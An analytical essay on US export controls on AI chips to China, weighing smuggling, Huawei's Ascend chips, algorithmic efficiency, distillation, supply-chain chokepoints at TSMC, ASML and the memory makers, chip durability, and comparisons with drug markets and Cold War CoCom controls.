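Critics are right that buyers who pay two or three times the US price for a server that Nvidia won't repair must find the local alternatives inadequate. But smuggling would look the same whether those alternatives perform badly or are in short supply.

Evidence from 2026 points to both problems. Huawei launched the Ascend 950PR in March and presented it as an inference chip. Semafor reported in April that some of China's biggest technology companies were rushing to get Huawei chips after a new AI model suggested the chips could perform at a very high level. But in June, large data centre customers were still testing the 950PR, and Tom's Hardware described its output as limited.

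Huawei's software is a second obstacle. Developers write AI programs for Nvidia chips with CUDA, a set of programming tools that Nvidia has been building for nearly two decades. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is far behind. A company that moves to Ascend chips has to adapt its programs and retrain its engineers before it gets any useful work out of the new chips. It doesn't have to repeat all of this work for the next order, so once it has switched, it has less reason to go back to Nvidia.

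The worldwide memory shortage affects Chinese chips too, and one trader said rising component prices had made it harder to move away from Nvidia.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that China's plentiful green energy would let its companies get by with larger numbers of less efficient chips. That energy would help if electricity were the limit, but it doesn't help a company that can't get enough chips. The people who spoke to Reuters in December said that Chinese factories couldn't keep up with demand.

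### Better algorithms

Chinese developers can also try to do more with the chips they have. Chatham House uses DeepSeek's success at this as the basis for its main argument against relying on the controls, but doesn't measure how much computing power DeepSeek's methods save.

Better algorithms can shorten the delay that export controls impose, but they don't end it if both sides use them. Suppose a Chinese developer has a fifth of an American rival's computing power, and improved algorithms triple what everyone can do with a given chip each year. The Chinese developer can then match the American's present model in about a year and a half (ln 5 ÷ ln 3). If algorithms improve sixfold a year, it takes about eleven months. If they only double, it takes two years and four months. The American developer uses the same improvements, so it stays ahead by the same amount of time. The delay disappears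 only if the Chinese developer consistently finds better algorithms and the American can't copy them.

Better algorithms matter much less if the controls are meant to keep a lead than if they are meant to stop a rival from building a particular dangerous model. As algorithms improve, the rival will eventually be able to build that model with the chips it has, so the controls can only delay it.

Recent experience suggests that algorithms don't make up for lost chips quickly. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the Chinese developer Z.AI has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model since the US restricted remote access. Moonshot AI warned that losing overseas computing power could lengthen the time between major releases from six months to more than a year. Moonshot has some reason to exaggerate, though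 such a warning also alarms its investors. The grey market price of a B300 server also rose fivefold in a year, whereas demand for chips should have weakened after DeepSeek's success if efficient algorithms were a good substitute. Efficient algorithms may even increase demand for chips, since a chip that does more work is worth more to its owner.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, which contain much of what the stronger model's developer needed a great deal of computing power to find out. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples produced with its large R1 model to train six smaller ones. At an illustrative average of 5,000 tokens each, those examples would total 4 billion tokens. DeepSeek had trained the model underlying R1 on nearly 15 trillion, almost four thousand times as many.

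The comparison makes distillation look better than it is, because DeepSeek built its six student models from open models that Alibaba and Meta had already trained at great expense. Distillation is a cheap way to improve an existing model, and it can save a company much of the cost of working out good answers for itself.

Distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers, is a limited substitute for chips. It can't begin until the other model exists and can be queried, so a company that relies on it will usually trail the leaders, though perhaps by only a few months. American developers can make distillation harder by watching for customers who request answers in bulk. A company also needs chips to serve its users after training. A small distilled model needs fewer chips per answer, but Chinese developers whose usage has grown sixfold in a few months may still need more chips overall.

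### Do the controls speed up China's own industry?

Many critics of the controls think their worst effect is to build up the competitors of American chipmakers. The best recent evidence is the 2027 plans of China's largest buyers. Four people told Reuters that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers because of the remote access rule. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.4 billion) on Nvidia chips. It is considering moving up to half of its budget for Nvidia chips and related hardware to Huawei and perhaps Enflame, a chipmaker that Tencent backs. Alibaba plans to spend more on its own chip unit, T-Head, and ByteDance on its own designs.

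The companies haven't settled the amounts in these plans and are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule. According to the same report, Chinese cloud companies' total AI spending will probably grow more slowly, and one source expected Tencent's to fall. Chinese chipmakers may therefore get a larger share of a smaller total than expected. They also can't make many more chips in 2027 to fill the extra orders, because the foundry SMIC has had trouble expanding and TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers under the new US rules. In the short run, much of the money will probably go into higher prices, though these also give chipmakers more to invest.

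Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the export controls of October 2022. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and published its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015, with accompanying targets for the country to meet 70 percent of its own chip needs by 2025. Cambricon dates from 2016, and Enflame, T-Head and Huawei's Ascend line from 2018. Some of the later efforts may have been a response to earlier American measures, such as the restrictions on ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019, but the fund and the plan predate those measures.

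Beijing's delay of H200 chips at customs is more recent evidence for the same view. Bargaining over the terms of sale could explain some of the delay, but if American export controls were Beijing's only problem, it would have let the chips in.

The controls seem to have changed customers' behaviour. Beijing could pay for factories, but the big internet companies kept buying Nvidia chips for as long as they could get them. The controls gave Huawei and Cambricon buyers who had strong reasons to put up with worse software and report its faults. Powell and Pacula found much the same in the opioid market, where new customers arrived first and the product changed a few years later. I therefore expect some acceleration in Chinese chip development, but nobody can say by how many years, because there is no China without controls to compare.

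The controls wouldn't necessarily be a mistake even if they greatly sped up the growth of Chinese chip production. In a hypothetical example, China would import chips equivalent to 2 million H100s a year without controls and 800,000 with them. Chinese factories make the equivalent of 300,000 in the first year, and their output grows 30 percent a year without controls and 50 percent with them.

| Year | Supply that year, no controls | Supply that year, controls | Total so far, no controls | Total so far, controls |
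|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3m | 1.1m | 2.3m | 1.1m |
| 4 | 2.7m | 1.8m | 9.9m | 5.6m |
| 6 | 3.1m | 3.1m | 15.8m | 11.0m |
| 9 | 4.4m | 8.5m | 27.6m | 29.7m |

China has less computing power under the controls for eight years and more from the ninth. If the controls raise the growth rate only to 40 percent, China doesn't catch up to where it would have been without them until the twelfth year. Someone who thinks the next five years of AI will decide a great deal could gladly accept this tradeoff, while someone who expects a long commercial rivalry could reject it. Both could believe that the controls speed up Chinese industry, since their disagreement is about AI.

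Time is also the main difference between chips and drugs. A substitute drug works at once, and heroin deaths began to rise within a month of the new OxyContin pill's release. A substitute chip takes years to build. The United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in September 2020, and Huawei did not launch the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with an advanced chip made in China, until August 2023. Chatham House counts the phone as a failure of the controls. They did fail in the end, but only after a delay of three years.

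Once a chip industry exists, however, it may be permanent. Drug markets can also change for good, and Pardo and colleagues describe fentanyl's spread as having a "ratchet-like persistence". But drug users can go back to the old drug if it returns, as Lithuanian heroin users did. Chinese companies that have rewritten their software for Huawei chips would find it harder to go back to Nvidia. Many would probably still prefer Nvidia if it stayed well ahead, and analysts who spoke to Reuters saw no assurance that Chinese chips would narrow the gap. The Chinese government might not let them switch back, though. When Washington reopened part of the market by allowing H200 sales, Nvidia sold almost nothing.

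## How chips differ: few makers, lasting hardware, lawful buyers

Only a handful of companies make the main parts of a leading AI chip, so export controls can deny Chinese chipmakers the best foreign machines and factories and slow their efforts to catch up with Nvidia. No government has that much control over the cocaine supply. Chips also keep working for years, whereas a drug can be used only once. Companies that buy smuggled chips in China mostly break no Chinese law.

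### Why so few companies make leading chips

An AI chip starts with a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations. In a step called advanced packaging, a factory joins the die to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed it data. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), TSMC makes and packages the dies for the leading American designers. The memory comes from three companies: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

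TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's advanced chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports that the company's share of all contract chipmaking, including less advanced chips, reached a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

TSMC depends in turn on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, against 193 for the best older machines, and shorter wavelengths print finer circuits. A factory without EUV has to print the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and ruins more chips. The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep these machines out of China. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* predicts that China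 will, as a result, stay at roughly the 7-nanometre generation of chips for many years. It quotes ASML's chief executive as saying that China will lag the West by 10 to 15 years.

China is trying to build lithography machines itself, but each one needs parts that are almost as hard to make as the whole machine. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* that the flagship Chinese machine, an older type, uses lenses that the German firm Zeiss sells only to ASML. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts Chinese output at five lithography machines a year, against ASML's 130. Chinese output will presumably rise.

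EUV is harder still. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source and promised a commercial version in three to five years. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that the prototype performs far below what a factory needs, and that experts doubt China can build a usable EUV machine within a decade. The two professors Jo interviewed work in South Korea, whose chipmakers compete with China's, but one of them noted that China announced an older kind of lithography machine some years ago and that he has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

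A separate project in Shenzhen has built a whole prototype EUV machine. TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* reports that the official target for working chips is 2028, while people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. As of August 2026, the project had not made any working chips.

When coca growing shrank in Peru and Bolivia in the 1990s, Colombian farmers more than replaced the lost area within five years. Opium growers were slower to respond to the Taliban's 2022 ban, but any farmer with suitable land can plant poppies next season. By contrast, a company trying to compete with ASML in chipmaking machines would first have to find an optics supplier comparable to Zeiss.

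### After the first sale

Critics of the controls reply that the manufacturers govern only the first sale, and that TSMC and ASML can't control where a server goes afterward. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee* reports that TSMC itself warns investors about this risk. CSIS notes that customers billed in Singapore accounted for 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue in one recent year, but only 2 percent of revenue came from goods shipped there. Plenty of lawful companies pay through Singapore, so the gap doesn't prove smuggling, but it does show that Nvidia's billing records are a poor guide to where its chips end up.

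Manufacturers also earn more by selling more. On 2 December 2024, BIS announced limits on HBM exports to China and gave companies until 31 December to comply fully. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of HBM to China that month. Epoch AI values those stacks at about $1.4 billion. At eight stacks per chip, they would be enough for 875,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors.

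Samsung had struggled to sell its memory to Western AI chip designers, so unlike Nvidia it had few other customers waiting. All three memory makers have such customers now, since they have effectively sold out and the shortage should last through 2027. The December 2024 rush is a better guide to how they might behave once the shortage ends.

The companies at the chokepoint also answer to different governments. According to Patel and colleagues, Japan and the Netherlands often match new American controls on chipmaking equipment six months late or not at all. Chinese factories order years' worth of machines in the meantime, and many Japanese suppliers earn well over 40 percent of their revenue in China. Similarly, American tablet makers supplied methamphetamine laboratories for as long as the law exempted tablets.

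Still, a dominant manufacturer can hinder a suspected smuggler by refusing to sell. A coca grower's refusal wouldn't have that effect, because the trafficker can go to the next farm. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department, the Department of Justice (2026) says investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on a "no sell" list the next month. Megaspeed would then have had to find somebody willing to buy Nvidia chips on its behalf. But it had already been importing the chips since 2023.

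### The dies TSMC made for Huawei

The hardest case for defenders of source control involves the foundry TSMC. The United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, but other Chinese chip designers could still order from it. One of them, Sophgo, ordered a chip that closely resembled the Ascend 910, an AI processor TSMC had made for Huawei. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to identify their makers, then found a chip made by TSMC in Huawei's newer Ascend 910B. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* reports that TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied any link to Huawei.

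US government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Patel and colleagues put the number above 2.9 million, and analysts quoted in TrendForce's *TSMC Could Face $1B+ Penalty in U.S. Probe* (2025) say nearly 3 million.

Huawei's 910C contains two dies, so 2.9 million dies would be enough for 1.45 million processors. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites DeepSeek researchers who found that a 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an H100. The dies could supply up to 870,000 H100-equivalents (1,450,000 × 0.6), or 600,000 if there were only 2 million dies. Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is 660,000. Huawei may have obtained as much computing power from one foundry as all the smugglers combined, though it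 surely ruined some of the dies in packaging.

TSMC had little to gain from this business. In April 2025 Reuters reported that the company could face a penalty of $1 billion or more (*TSMC could face US$1 billion fine*, South China Morning Post). The law allows fines of up to twice the value of the unlawful sales, so a $1 billion fine implies sales of at least $500 million, about half a percent of TSMC's 2024 revenue of roughly $90 billion. Careless screening is a more likely explanation than greed. TSMC has the design of every chip it makes, and it had made the Ascend 910, so it could have compared the two designs before it shipped millions of dies.

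Critics can fairly say that the tightest chokepoint in the supply chain failed and that an outside laboratory, not the foundry or the US government, found the evidence. Defenders can reply that once TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, the company had no equivalent foundry to turn to and lived off its stock of dies. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported in October that TechInsights had found TSMC dies in several samples of the 910C as well. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the stock to run out within nine months. When it does, Huawei will have to rely on the Chinese foundry SMIC, which discards a larger share of what it makes.

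Concentrated production therefore seems to make breaches rarer but much larger. No single cocaine laboratory could double a country's supply by deceiving one factory. Patel and colleagues believe, but do not claim to have shown, that Huawei still uses shell companies to have network switches and data centre processors made at TSMC.

### Chips accumulate

If interdiction halved the supply of cocaine, users would have to halve their consumption once dealers ran through their stocks. Halving the supply of smuggled chips would have a much weaker effect on Chinese companies' computing power in the first year, because they would still have all the chips that arrived earlier.

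Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, which raised the total to 663,000. If enforcement halved the flow to 240,000 in 2026, the stock would still grow by 36 percent, to 903,000. A complete halt would leave the stock at 663,000.

Chips also break, and owners retire them. The table gives the smuggled stock at the end of 2026 in H100-equivalents, assuming that a fixed share of the chips in place at the start of the year is lost in these ways by year's end.

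| Smuggled in 2026 | No chips drop out | 10 percent drop out | 30 percent drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480,000 (same as 2025) | 1,143,000 (+72%) | 1,077,000 (+62%) | 944,000 (+42%) |
| 240,000 (half) | 903,000 (+36%) | 837,000 (+26%) | 704,000 (+6%) |
| 48,000 (a tenth) | 711,000 (+7%) | 645,000 (−3%) | 512,000 (−23%) |
| None | 663,000 (no change) | 597,000 (−10%) | 464,000 (−30%) |

If smuggling were halved, the stock of smuggled chips would shrink only if more than 36 percent of them went out of use in a year (240,000 ÷ 663,000). That seems unlikely, because nearly three quarters of the stock arrived in 2025 and is still fairly new. Older chips also stay in use for a long time, judging by what Chinese buyers were paying for A100 servers in 2026.

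Chip failures could hurt smugglers' customers more than lawful buyers, because Nvidia doesn't service smuggled chips. If 2 percent of chips failed each year (an illustrative rate), and one dead chip put a whole server of eight out of use because nobody could repair it, about 15 percent of servers would stop working in a year (1 − 0.98⁸). An owner with many servers could bring the loss back towards 2 percent by moving good chips from one broken machine to another, but a small company with a single server couldn't. There seem to be no published failure rates for smuggled servers, so the middle column of the table is a reasonable guess.

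Ageing matters more in relative terms, because the rest of the world keeps buying newer chips. The smuggled stock was about 3 percent of the world's 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the world's stock doubled in 2026 and smuggling halved, the smuggled share would fall to about 2 percent (903,000 ÷ 44 million), even though the smuggled stock would have grown by a third. Doubling is plausible, since Epoch AI estimates that the four largest US chip designers increased their spending on components from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. Halving smuggling would therefore help a good deal if the aim is to keep China behind the United States, but much less if the aim is to keep Chinese developers below a fixed amount of computing power, because chips already in the country count towards that amount for as long as they run.

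Durability also makes each interception worth more. Seizing a kilogram of cocaine prevents the use of one kilogram, but seizing a server that would have run for five years denies the buyer about 350,000 chip-hours (8 chips × 8,760 hours × 5 years). Stopping a chip in 2023 therefore did more for the controls than stopping the same chip today, because the buyer would have been using it ever since.

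### Buyers who break no Chinese law

Most governments punish both possessing and selling cocaine. In China, dealing in smuggled chips is generally legal once somebody has paid the border taxes, so traders can advertise. Many of the listings Grunewald and Fist found on Chinese marketplaces included photographs. The buyers include ordinary businesses. The $120 million order that Nvidia staff had to inspect, for example, was for a maker of electrical appliances. Dealers inside China therefore don't have to hide as drug dealers do, which weakens one of the main effects of a ban.

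Large buyers are still far easier to identify than drug users. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in one place, often tens of thousands. The American developer xAI had 200,000 H100s in a single cluster in Memphis by early 2025, according to CSIS. A server of eight H100s draws 10 kilowatts, so that cluster would draw 250 megawatts before cooling, as much as a small city. Even 10,000 H100s would draw 12.5 megawatts. Large orders are also conspicuous. In Grunewald and Fist's model, a typical Chinese dealer sells about 1,560 chips a year, so an order for 10,000 would equal the annual sales of about six dealers.

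Developers also publish descriptions of their models, which often name the hardware. Grunewald and Fist counted 22 notable models developed entirely in China whose training chips were known, and only two were trained on Chinese chips. Some developers have come under suspicion without an inspection. IFP's *The H20 Problem* concludes that Tencent and DeepSeek very likely broke US limits on the use of American chips in supercomputers. Nvidia had sold these chips lawfully and made them for the Chinese market, so the suspected breach was in how the buyers used them.

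Knowing who the buyers are doesn't let American officials search or arrest them. The US chip-smuggling cases described earlier are all against suppliers and middlemen. An outsider also can't tell from a building's size and electricity supply whether it contains smuggled B300s, approved H20s or Huawei processors.

That leaves sanctions. A company on the Commerce Department's Entity List needs a licence to buy American technology, and the government has used this and similar powers against ZTE and Huawei. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance do business abroad and have a lot to lose from sanctions. Their plans to shift spending from Nvidia to Chinese suppliers after the remote access rule suggest that they take US rules seriously, although they may simply have lost the chips they were counting on. But Leiphone's account of one large company trying to buy 10,000 B300 servers suggests that fear of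 sanctions doesn't always deter companies when computing power is scarce.

Lawful buyers are easier to find than drug users but harder to punish. A cautious company can rent smuggled servers from a small data centre operator instead of buying them. Any American penalty then falls on the operator, and the company can move to another one. Threats of sanctions also lose most of their force once the US government has carried them out. Huawei has been under sanctions since 2019, so it loses little by breaking another American rule.

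### The Cold War controls

The chip controls also have a precedent outside drug policy. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to restrict sales of computers, machine tools, telecommunications equipment and many other goods to the Soviet bloc. Like the chip controls, CoCom aimed to hold back a rival state's technology, and it worked through lawful manufacturers. It was an informal agreement between governments, not a treaty.

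Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, conclude that CoCom worked overall, despite the smuggled computers they list. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, is more doubtful but cites two judgements in CoCom's favour. Philip Hanson, who wrote the standard study of how the Soviet Union acquired Western technology, thought the embargo probably delayed Soviet military progress. Maurice Mountain, who ran the US Defense Department's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that the controls had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years in electronics. His figure deserves some caution because he was assessing his own department's work.

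The evidence that CoCom leaked is more detailed. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, set up a branch in 1963 to acquire Western technology, and by the early 1980s about a thousand of its agents were doing so. A senior CIA official said in 1982 that the Soviet intelligence services had obtained about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology that the Soviet Union held. Using documents from a source inside the KGB branch, the Defense Department calculated that such acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later.

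These numbers don't fit together well. Mountain's estimate of two to five years dates from 1978, when the later calculation implies the lead was still about ten years. The Defense Department produced that calculation in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration wanted tighter controls and had a reason to make the losses look large. Neither figure is reliable, but both put the United States several years ahead after decades of leakage.

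The best-known leak shows how one seller's cheating spreads to others. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and the Norwegian state firm Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine had refused earlier requests but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment. Norwegian officials recorded the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, a kind of false paperwork that chip investigators would recognise. Because the machines lasted, one sale improved every propeller the shipyard made on them afterwards.

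Governments also weakened the controls lawfully, through exceptions. By the détente years of the 1970s, members were requesting thousands a year. One exception let an American company sell the Soviet Union machines for grinding precision ball bearings, and the sale probably made Soviet missiles more accurate. Case-by-case licences for H200s are the nearest equivalent in the chip controls.

According to both accounts, the Soviet Union stayed behind despite obtaining so much Western technology because it used that technology poorly. Factories copied Western equipment so slowly that it was out of date by the time they had finished. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck plant, military factories, the state tourist company and the Soviet Olympic Committee all trying to obtain the same IBM computer. This weakens the case that CoCom worked, because a badly run economy might have fallen behind without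 any embargo. It also makes CoCom a poor guide to China, whose companies use foreign technology well. An Nvidia server is also easier to use than a chemical plant, and a Chinese developer who already writes software for Nvidia chips can start using a smuggled one almost at once.

CoCom also had more suppliers who could break the rules. Many firms in many countries made computers and machine tools, so the Soviet Union could try another supplier whenever one refused, and Toshiba could excuse its sales by pointing to French ones. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, so it has no competitor whose cheating would tempt it to cheat. Memory is closer to the Cold War pattern because it has three manufacturers, and any one that holds back has to trust the other two to do the same. In December 2024, Samsung sold as much as it could before the deadline.
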